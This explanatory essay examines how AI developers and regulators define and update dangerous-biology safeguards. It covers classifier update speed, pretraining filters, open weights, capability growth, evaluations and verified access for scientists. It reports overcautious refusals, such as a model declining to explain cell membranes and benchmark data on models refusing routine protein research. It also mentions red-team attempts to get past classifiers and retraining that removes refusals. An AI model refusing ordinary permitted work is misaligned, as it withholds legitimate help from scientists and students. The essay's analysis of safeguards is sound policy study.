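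This case was also easier to define than dangerous biology. A regulator can see what an image shows, although it may still have to establish whether the person consented. An explanation of how a virus spreads has no such visible sign of harm. The seven-year lag on a subject with visible victims is discouraging for subjects where officials would also have to agree on what counts as harmful.

### California's definition and its annual review

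The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not given any federal agency broad powers to regulate AI, and describes the companies' frameworks as self-governance. But a California law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk".

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of conduct by the model, such as expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form, unless the only source is another AI model. Without that last condition, AI systems could make an answer acceptable simply by repeating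 it, which is a weakness of standards based on common knowledge.

California's legal threshold is much lower than the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. An attack that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but fall far short of either company's threshold.

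Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by keeping separate documents for legal purposes. In a footnote to its main framework, Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. According to its page on voluntary commitments, the legal document also covers nuclear and radiological threats, which the main framework's thresholds do not. Google has kept a single framework. The GovAI commentary tentatively welcomes Google's approach and considers separate documents unnecessary.

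California's lawmakers expected some of their definitions to become outdated. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The legislature then decides. The review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so nobody is required to check whether 50 deaths or "expert-level" help is still the right standard.

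### Speed and accountability

A company can rewrite a category in a day, but the large developers usually allow more time for changes to their usage policies. OpenAI announced its latest changes on 21 October 2026 and applied them from 20 November, and Anthropic gave a month's notice in 2025. Anthropic also offers to email customers when its policy changes. This notice is largely a courtesy, though, and a company that discovered a serious danger would have good reason to skip it, much as CDC did with the SARS hybrids in 2021.

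The more important difference is whether people can challenge a rule once it is made. CDC still had to take comments on the hybrids after listing them. A user who thinks OpenAI has misapplied its policy can appeal the decision but not the rule, and the appeal goes to OpenAI itself. A scientist whose subject becomes off limits gets no hearing or published reasons to contest, and usually can't go to court. The only real remedy is to switch to another company's model, which may have similar restrictions.

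The same freedom lets companies correct their mistakes quickly. In 2025 Anthropic relaxed its ban on political content after users complained that it prevented legitimate research and civic education. By comparison, removing *Brucella* from the select agent list took almost ten years. Companies can also tighten a rule before anyone is harmed, while legislators tend to wait for a scandal. But changing a rule quickly doesn't guarantee a faster safeguard, because the model or classifier has to change too.

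It makes sense to let companies define details that change often, such as which kinds of laboratory question deserve extra scrutiny. It is harder to justify letting them decide how much harm society should tolerate, since their thresholds differ so much from California's. SB 53 and the EU code leave the details to companies but require them to explain changes to their frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

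Anthropic keeps its framework for SB 53 separate from the document that contains its threshold for new weapons, so the duty to justify changes may not apply to the thresholds in that document. When the company changed the new-weapons threshold in May 2026, it explained the change in a single clause.

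## How fast can each part of an AI safeguard be updated?

Once a company has reworded a content category, it still has to update the safeguards that apply it. The quickest to update is a classifier that reads the policy each time it runs. The slowest is a model with weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone can download, because the developer can't take the copies back. Developers say little about how long their updates take, so the order below mostly reflects how much work each update involves.

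| Part of the safeguard | What an update involves | Evidence on the time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads a policy | Editing the text | Less time than retraining a classifier, according to OpenAI |
| Classifier trained on generated examples | New examples, training, calibration and tests | No figure from Anthropic |
| Refusals trained into the model | Further training and tests | At most seven days in one case |
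| Filtering of pretraining data | Training a new model from the start | Depends on when the next model is due |
| Openly released weights | Impossible for copies already downloaded | None |

### A classifier that reads the policy

A traditional classifier learns a policy only from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people first sort thousands of examples into safe and unsafe, and the classifier then learns to reproduce their sorting. When the policy changes, the classifier has to be retrained on newly sorted examples.

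OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025. Like Nemotron 3.5, it takes a written policy along with the content to check, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. It gives a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI recommends this approach when a danger is new or changing, and when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier. A newly recognised biological or chemical danger would often meet both conditions.

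OpenAI developed the method for its own use in a tool called Safety Reasoner, where it says it can update policies "in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier". OpenAI gives no figure in hours or days, but the technology site Maginative describes the time as "hours, not weeks" in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. That estimate is plausible for the edit itself, but a careful developer would still test the new wording before relying on it, because a badly drafted sentence also takes effect immediately.

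OpenAI often launches a new model with stricter policies, then adjusts them as it learns how people use the model. The CDC likewise listed the SARS hybrids first and consulted afterwards.

This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning, so it doesn't apply Safety Reasoner to everything. In biology, a small, fast classifier picks out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content, using a detailed set of categories. The small classifier is of the traditional kind, so the speed of an update depends on whether it already passes on content about the new danger. If it does, new category text is enough. If it doesn't, the developer may have to retrain the classifier first.

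The other drawback is accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than one that reasons from a policy. In OpenAI's test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative. Both scores look poor partly because the test applies several policies to each item, and an answer counts as right only if it is correct under all of them.

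A developer can use both kinds of classifier. A policy-reading classifier could cover a new danger immediately while staff collect examples to train a more accurate one, much as the DEA's emergency orders cover a drug while officials prepare a permanent listing.

### A classifier trained on generated examples

Anthropic has automated the slowest part of the traditional method, collecting training examples. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is and isn't allowed. A language model uses the rules to write examples of both, and developers train the classifier on them. To cover a new danger, developers edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

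They also have to set its threshold, the confidence level at which the classifier blocks something. For the successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers usually chose a threshold at which the classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Changing the threshold later requires no retraining, but it only makes the whole classifier stricter or more lenient and can't add a new subject.

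Cunningham and colleagues don't report how long an update takes, but they do describe how the new system was tested. It ran on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 to measure how much it would refuse. Testers also spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past it, and found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts. Anthropic wouldn't need to repeat all of this for a small change to the rules, but for a large one, testing could easily take longer than writing the rules and training the classifier.

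The original system used one classifier for the user's question and another for the model's answer. The successor judges the question and answer together, in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, which needs almost no extra computing because the model has already produced that activity. The probe monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, the second stage. The researchers calculate that the extra computing is 3.5% of what the earlier design needed.

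The probe takes little compute to run and needed only about a quarter of the training data, but it depends on one model's internal activity. A company that releases a new model therefore has to train a new probe, even if the rules haven't changed.

False alarms also limit how quickly a developer can widen a category. The original system refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Its successor refused 0.05% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement appears smaller than a comparison of 0.38 with 0.05 would imply. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the successor.

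None of these percentages separates mistaken refusals from justified ones. An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of the effect on scientists, who are a small share of users but ask most of the difficult questions. The probe uses less compute than the larger classifiers, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so it may leave researchers somewhat worse off.

### Refusals inside the model

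Refusals trained into the model take more work to change. According to OpenAI, its main reasoning models learn the company's safety policies during training and use them to reason about what is safe. To change the policy, the developer has to train the model further and retest it, including on subjects the change wasn't meant to affect.

A recent case gives some idea of the time this takes. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and published the dates in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026):

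- **26 October 2026**: SecureBio received access to early versions of the model.
- **30 October**: it reported that one version, with OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of hazardous biology tasks. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions.
- **6 November**: it received an updated version, which refused every request in the test.
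- **17 November**: OpenAI released the model.

The repair therefore took at most seven days, but OpenAI's earlier models had already refused such requests, so the company presumably had suitable training material, which it might lack for an entirely new danger. The report doesn't describe what OpenAI changed. The versions with full safeguards blocked every request from the start, so the public was never exposed to the fault.

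SecureBio still considers the refusals important because a developer may switch off the classifiers for trusted customers. The case is also a warning that retraining can remove a model's refusals without anyone deciding to, whereas an entry on a legal list normally stays until officials remove it. Developers therefore have to retest old categories with every new model, as well as add new ones.

### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

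In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns from an enormous collection of text. Later training teaches it to refuse some requests but leaves most of this knowledge in place. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that harmful patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them, and propose sorting the text into safe and unsafe before training begins.

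In August 2025, two groups tested removing dangerous knowledge from training data. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models from scratch. On a test of harmful capabilities, the models' margin above random guessing fell by 33%. On four-choice questions, for example, where guessing gives 25%, a score of 40% would fall to 35%. The models kept their useful abilities, but the filter didn't remove everything.

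In the other experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and its partners used a list of terms and a classifier to filter text on dual-use biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. They tested whether further training on the missing subject would bring the knowledge back. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have generally failed within a few dozen steps of such training. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

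*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers at Anthropic and Stanford, tests a more precise method that may do less damage to neighbouring subjects. It removes individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. The researchers used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion weights, filtering had roughly the same effect as cutting the computing power spent on learning medicine by a factor of 7,000. These models are small by current standards, so the largest ones may respond differently.

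Filtering training data has the same problem as control lists, because developers must decide what to remove before they train the model. A filter that uses terms is itself a list. A classifier for a whole topic is broader, but someone still has to define the topic, and the definition stays fixed for as long as anyone uses the model. If officials recognise a danger a month after training ends, the developer can improve the filter for the next model but not for the current one. A new version of a model doesn't always involve new pretraining, so frequent releases don't guarantee frequent changes to the filter.

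The model's knowledge is also fixed to some extent. A model can't have learned from a paper that appeared after its training ended, so the training-data filter didn't need to cover it. The filter fails mainly on text that was already public during training but that nobody yet considered dangerous.

However, a model can also use documents it receives after training, such as an article that a user pastes in or that the model finds with a search tool. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied this way, and concluded that filtering should be one of several layers of protection. This weakness matters more as models increasingly look things up instead of relying on their training. A classifier that checks the conversation can cover these documents, and developers can change its policy after the model is finished.

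### Weights that anyone can download

All the updates above assume that the developer controls the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. This increases transparency and supports open research. But EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* points out that refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only if people use the model through a service that the developer monitors. Someone who has the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model.

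After publishing a model's weights, a developer can release an improved version, but people may keep the old one, so there is no limit to how long those copies can stay out of date. When CDC listed the SARS virus, it had records of which institutions held it, but a developer usually doesn't know who has the weights and has no way to make them install an update.

The developer therefore has to judge the risk at release and can't act on a later judgement. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained the model without additional data on biology or cybersecurity, and concluded that its earlier worst-case estimates for the underlying models still applied. That argument is reasonable for the model itself, but the tools and documents that people can combine with it will keep improving,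 and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if they make those estimates out of date.

Filtering the pretraining data is attractive for open-weight models because it is hard to undo. But combining filtering with open release is the least flexible option, since developers can't change either one afterwards.

### How much capability grows during a delay

Whether a delay of a week or a year matters depends on how fast the technology changes. If a capability doubles every D months and a company revises a rule after L months, the capability will by then be 2^(L/D) times what it was when the rule was written.

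One estimate of D comes from METR, which measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 50% of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months (2^(3/3.6)), 10 in a year and 100 in two years.

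The result is sensitive to the doubling time, and METR's earlier estimates were longer. In January, METR (2026) calculated that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and about every 197 days over the whole period it had measured.

| Time until the rule is revised | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
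| Three months | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| One year | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Two years | 100 | 48 | 13 |

A one-week delay hardly matters in any column, but a two-year delay matters in all of them, although the size of the gap varies almost eightfold. Extending the calculation much further makes little sense. The six years it took to list the anthrax-like *Bacillus cereus* would give a factor of about a million, and nobody knows what a model with a million times the time horizon would be like.

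The doubling time seems to be one of the more reliable parts of METR's work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, accounts for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, although certain errors could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. If the same 10% margin applies to the 3.6-month doubling time, growth over one year is between about 8-fold and 13-fold.

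The calculation illustrates lag but does not measure biological risk. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can check the results. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. Laboratory work with living organisms is very different from a well-defined programming task.

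Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Models therefore progressed from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the time horizon grows tenfold while a rule stays the same, the change in ability may be modest or very large.

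GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a virology test and lower on two other biology tests. SecureBio saw "mixed changes" rather than a distinct step forward. Progress in dangerous biology may come in jumps that no doubling time predicts, so a policy could be adequate for a year and then outdated in a week.

### When general-purpose models began to design proteins

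Content categories might have relied on the boundary between specialised protein-design software and ordinary chatbots, but that boundary has already moved. Until recently, designing a protein required specialised software. For its work with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences, for example, OpenAI built a separate model, GPT-4b micro, and trained it on protein data.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that the designed proteins bound to all five targets tested. Older, specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Binding to a target is an ordinary aim in drug development and doesn't make a protein dangerous.

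This result affects rules that assume chatbots explain biology and specialised tools design it, which used to be a reasonable division. On that assumption, a company might have written its chatbot's categories around explanations and instructions, and a regulator might have aimed its design rules at the makers of specialised tools. Both would now have to check whether their wording covers a chatbot that does the designing. Function-based rules have an advantage because a ban on making an agent more harmful applies whichever kind of software someone uses.

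SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave early warning of the change. It found that an earlier OpenAI model, released to selected organisations on 26 June 2026, excelled at carrying out protein design workflows. A company that followed such reports had about five months to reconsider its categories before OpenAI published the laboratory results.

### Do tests of dangerous knowledge age too?

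Developers use tests to decide when their safeguards need strengthening, so an outdated test can delay an update even if the update itself is quick. Like a content category, a test reflects what someone considered dangerous when it was written.

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. Experts score 21.6% on it, and an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, according to SecureBio. No model is close to 100%, so the test can still distinguish better models from worse ones. But whether a model knew more than an expert was a meaningful question, and it now has a clear answer. It is much harder to say what a rise from 58% to 61% means for safety.

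A model can also do well on a test by exploiting clues in the questions, and old tests are more vulnerable to this. SecureBio therefore has an updated version of the virology test that makes this harder. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that version too, which suggests that such clues did little to raise its score on the original.

Safeguards can also distort the scores. In an earlier SecureBio assessment, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its other tests. SecureBio excludes refused questions from the score, because counting them as wrong would understate the model's knowledge. But the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the refused ones, so two models' scores may not be comparable. SecureBio therefore also tests versions without safeguards where developers provide them.

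Knowledge tests also can't measure what a model can do over a longer piece of work, even if their questions about viruses are up to date. In another of SecureBio's tests, an AI agent has to reproduce a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task.

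OpenAI has widened its tests in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), about a model for life scientists, includes question-based tests on laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but also tasks such as predicting what a protein does. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several more tests that OpenAI used in November. In one, the model had to predict the outcomes of 21 real experiments that seven academics had not yet made public, so it can't have learned the results in training. The test will lose that advantage when the results are published, and 21 experiments are too few to detect small improvements.

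In another new test, the model had to plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. According to the system card, there is no threshold yet for a concerning result. Even a new test that measures the right thing often has this problem, because it lacks the baseline and past scores that an older test has. Older tests are easier to interpret but may measure the wrong thing.

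A model that scores high on knowledge tests isn't necessarily dangerous in every respect. OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to find out whether GPT-6.2 Astra, without its biological safeguards, would produce ideas for new threats. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative ones. A company that relied only on the virology score might have expected the model to do this well.

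METR's own tests have become outdated too. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. It had a new set of harder tasks by November, but for those six months the best public models were partly beyond the range it could measure reliably.

### Finding out that a change is needed

Writing a new rule is seldom the slow step in updating an AI safeguard. For a classifier that reads a written policy, it is nearly the whole update. For trained classifiers and refusals, training and testing take longer than writing the rule, but the GPT-6.2 Astra case suggests that both can be done in days. Only filtering and open weights add long delays.

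It may take much longer to notice that a rule is out of date. Every update begins with someone finding a problem, which takes time even when people are looking for one. A METR evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. SecureBio reported the missing refusals in four days, but it had early access to the model and already had a test for that behaviour.

Companies also have to decide whether what they find calls for a change. OpenAI says that when it updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it assessed the new versions and then applied the same safeguards as before. That may well have been right, but such a decision relies on tests, and tests written for last year's dangers could support keeping outdated safeguards.

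A company depends on outside researchers, its own staff or an actual attempt at misuse to reveal a danger that no test covers. It can decide on a change much faster than the OPCW's members did for the Novichok agents, but its policy-reading classifier will keep applying the old text until someone realises that the text needs to change.

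## What does a category that is too broad cost, and does checking the user help?

A category that is too broad keeps people from using an AI model for legitimate work, and biologists have probably lost the most. Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier flags thousands of harmless ones for each dangerous one, and the wording of a request often doesn't show what the person will do with the answer. So OpenAI and Anthropic also check who is asking, and give approved scientists help that they withhold from everyone else. This should benefit the scientists who qualify, but neither company appears to have published figures on how well the checks work.

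### A model that wouldn't explain cell membranes

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the first public model in Mythos, the company's most capable class, according to The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). When a classifier flags a biology question, an older, less capable model answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

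The technology site The Verge tested Fable 5 on school-level questions, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026) reports the results in Chinese. The model declined to explain cell membranes, mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, the causes of hay fever and how asthma drugs work. It answered "What is DNA?" only occasionally. It discussed chemistry much more readily, and briefly described the explosive TNT without explaining how to make it. The older model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave complete answers to nearly everything that Fable 5 declined, so users could generally still get an answer, but from a less capable model.

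That matters little to a student asking about hay fever, but more to a scientist who chose Fable 5 for its ability in biology. Anthropic had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned about the fallbacks.

Anthropic had made the category this broad on purpose. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give attackers capabilities they could not find elsewhere, and that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company instead blocked almost all biology, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless.

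Anthropic narrowed the category on 7 August, 59 days after the launch, whereas regulators took almost ten years to remove *Brucella* from the select agent list. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it on updated data. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

The 85% is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't say how many questions had triggered a fallback before the update. If nearly every biology question did, roughly one in seven still would. The remaining fallbacks mostly affect professionals. Anthropic expected the update to help with everyday health questions, biology lessons and clinical tasks, but the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

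### Refusals of routine protein research

In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues) tested how 19 models respond to requests for help with protein design. The researchers, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, had noticed that one developer's model would answer a routine request while another's refused it outright in the same week.

They wrote 47 sets of three requests. The requests in each set describe the same task but have different targets. The first targets a harmless human protein, the second targets a protein from a riskier microbe, and the third targets a toxin or a protein from a select agent or another pathogen that requires the highest level of containment. They also wrote 15 openly harmful requests that any model should refuse. They put every request to every model five times.

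| Model | Refused: human protein | Refused: select agent or toxin | Difference (points) | Refused: openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 67.1 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 | 100% |
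| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 | 1.3% |

The difference column measures how well a model distinguishes risky targets from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored much lower than Opus 4.5. It refused more than twice as many requests about human proteins, which blocked more legitimate work. It caught nothing more in the riskiest group, select agents and toxins, because Opus 4.5 already refused all of those requests. Mistral Large 3 answered almost everything, including the openly harmful requests, so a low refusal rate isn't a sign of good judgement either.

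Refusals also depended on the task. The four Anthropic models in the test together refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein, but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Refusals are especially disruptive in this field because scientists increasingly use language models to run a series of specialised programs, and one refusal stops the whole series.

The test is less informative about dangerous targets. The requests in the third group describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote, so a model that refuses all of them is cautious but not necessarily accurate. The researchers also relied partly on the select agent list to decide which targets belonged in this group, so their test has the same gaps as the list. They used ordinary public access, so the results don't show how a model would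 respond to a verified scientist.

There seems to be no comparable test for chemists or clinicians. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes the general problem, describing the company's approach as conservative and admitting that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

### Why better wording isn't enough

Developers can prevent many wrong refusals by describing a category more precisely, as Anthropic did in August, but some will remain however good the description is. An example with invented figures shows why.

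Suppose people send a model ten million biology requests, and ten of them are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | About 50,000 | About 9,950,000 | 9,999,990 |

Only about one flag in 5,300 is correct, even though the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by a million to one, so even a very small error rate produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. If the developer cut the wrong flags by 85%, as much as Anthropic cut its fallbacks, 7,500 would remain. For half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a million.

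The developer could make the classifier more lenient, but it would then miss more of the ten harmful requests. Wording the category better avoids this trade-off only where harmful and harmless requests differ in content, and in biology they often don't. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine developer and an attacker could type the same question, and no description of that question would tell them apart.

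How much the wrong flags matter depends on what a flag triggers. Switching to a slightly weaker model fifty thousand times may be tolerable, but suspending fifty thousand accounts would not be. Human reviewers would struggle to find ten dangerous conversations among that many.

### Verified access

If the content of a request doesn't show whether it is harmful, a developer can also consider who sent it. In the invented example, suppose that verified scientists send 40,000 of the 50,000 harmless requests that the classifier flags, and one of the ten harmful requests. Exempting these scientists would reduce the wrong flags to 10,000, but the classifier would miss one or two harmful requests instead of none or one. Whether the exemption is worthwhile depends on how much damage the extra missed request could do and how carefully the developer chose whom to exempt. In practice, developers can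 loosen the safeguards for these users instead of removing them entirely.

OpenAI has one access programme for its mainline models and another for its most capable biology models. The first, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is for organisations. Applicants must prove their identity and show that their research fits their institutional mission. They may then use the models only for purposes OpenAI has approved, which can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. OpenAI also asks applicants to confirm that they have controls against insider misuse and a named person in charge of those controls. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

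The second programme covers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life scientists that OpenAI introduced in April 2026. OpenAI reserves it for organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate life sciences research and maintain strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI first offered it as a research preview and has accepted eligible organisations worldwide since 11 September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

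Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several models with safeguards that permit more biology. The most capable is Mythos 5.2, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, so an approved organisation gets looser safeguards without getting a more capable model.

Anthropic's published scores for the two versions give some idea of how much users gain from approval. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, so the public safeguards made little difference. On a protein design test, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 but no score for Fable 5.2, presumably because the safeguards would interfere. A protein designer therefore has much more to gain from approval than most other scientists.

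These scores measure usefulness, not safety. In late August, Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was developing with the US government, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it has accepted or rejected, how long approval takes or how often approved users break the rules. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge whether the checks keep out the right people.

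Both companies continue to monitor users after approving them. OpenAI may demand more documents or suspend access at any time, and Anthropic stores conversations with Mythos models for safety monitoring. Reviewing a whole account, rather than one request at a time, can reveal a worrying pattern in questions that are individually harmless. It can also help clear a user whose questions look alarming individually but fit the project the company approved.

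### How approval compares with a licence

Control lists have long combined a ban with permission for selected users. Registered laboratories can hold select agents, and registered researchers can study Schedule I drugs, including the harmless members of a banned family. This lets governments keep a list broad without ending all research on what it covers. DNA suppliers check both the customer and the sequence.

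A company's approval is a contract, unlike a government licence, which rests on public law. OpenAI can end a customer's access at its "sole discretion" without a refund, and can change the terms by posting new ones. A laboratory registered for a select agent can receive it from any other registered laboratory, but Anthropic presumably doesn't accept OpenAI's approval, so a laboratory that wants both companies' models has to apply twice.

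The penalties are milder too, since an organisation that breaks OpenAI's terms mainly risks losing access and paying damages, not prison. Inspectors can visit a registered laboratory and check its samples and records, but an approved AI user can copy an answer and send it to anyone, and the developer may never find out.

Licensing causes delays and uncertainty of its own. In 2020, exporters couldn't tell whether they needed a licence to ship the pandemic virus. Verified access could cause similar problems if approval takes months or if scientists can't predict which projects will qualify.

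### Small laboratories and poorer countries

A large university or drug company can meet OpenAI's conditions much more easily than a three-person start-up. The insider controls include regularly reviewing who has access and dividing duties between staff, which hardly works when one person does everything. Most customers must also agree to cover certain legal costs if someone breaks the terms using their access. Scientists without an institution can't get access this way.

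Access also depends on location. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that GPT-Rosalind was at first available only to qualified customers in the United States. Organisations elsewhere waited almost five months. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government later lifted the restrictions, but a researcher abroad can evidently lose access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

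The companies have responded partly by subsidising access. In August, Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, OpenAI pays the access costs of vetted developers who build tools for early warning, diagnostics and vaccines. But the main obstacle is restrictions on who can use which models, not money. Biologists and chemists on Anthropic's free plan are still limited to its Opus-class models for professional work, while organisations that pass the full vetting can use Mythos.

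A better defence is that verification leaves small laboratories no worse off, in absolute terms, than a system with the same safeguards for everyone. But they may still fall behind competitors with better tools. Under Anthropic's subscription plan, a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution goes through verification once and can then add the other researchers in the laboratory. Developers could help small laboratories by using a similar arrangement for more sensitive access, with a university or national academy taking responsibility for several small groups.

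### Privacy

Scientists may have to reveal unpublished results and commercial secrets to get useful help from a model. Anthropic keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default, and a drug company may not want another firm to hold its plans even for that long. Verification also requires personal information, such as the identities and affiliations of staff, and OpenAI expects customers to run background checks where appropriate.

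Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that automatically monitors conversations within the customer's own infrastructure, so Anthropic would not need to store the data. Until it is available, some cybersecurity customers can keep their existing agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists, who for now may have to choose between confidentiality and the best model.

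### False credentials and insiders

An attacker could invent an organisation or steal an approved user's account. OpenAI treats false information as a material breach of contract, but that is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack. The identity checks are more useful, because setting up a convincing institution takes time and leaves traces, while anyone can type "I am a vaccine researcher" into a chat.

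In June, Anthropic cut off every user of the two models, including Americans, because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Checking an organisation's documents before granting access is slower and should be more reliable, but it doesn't show who uses the models afterwards.

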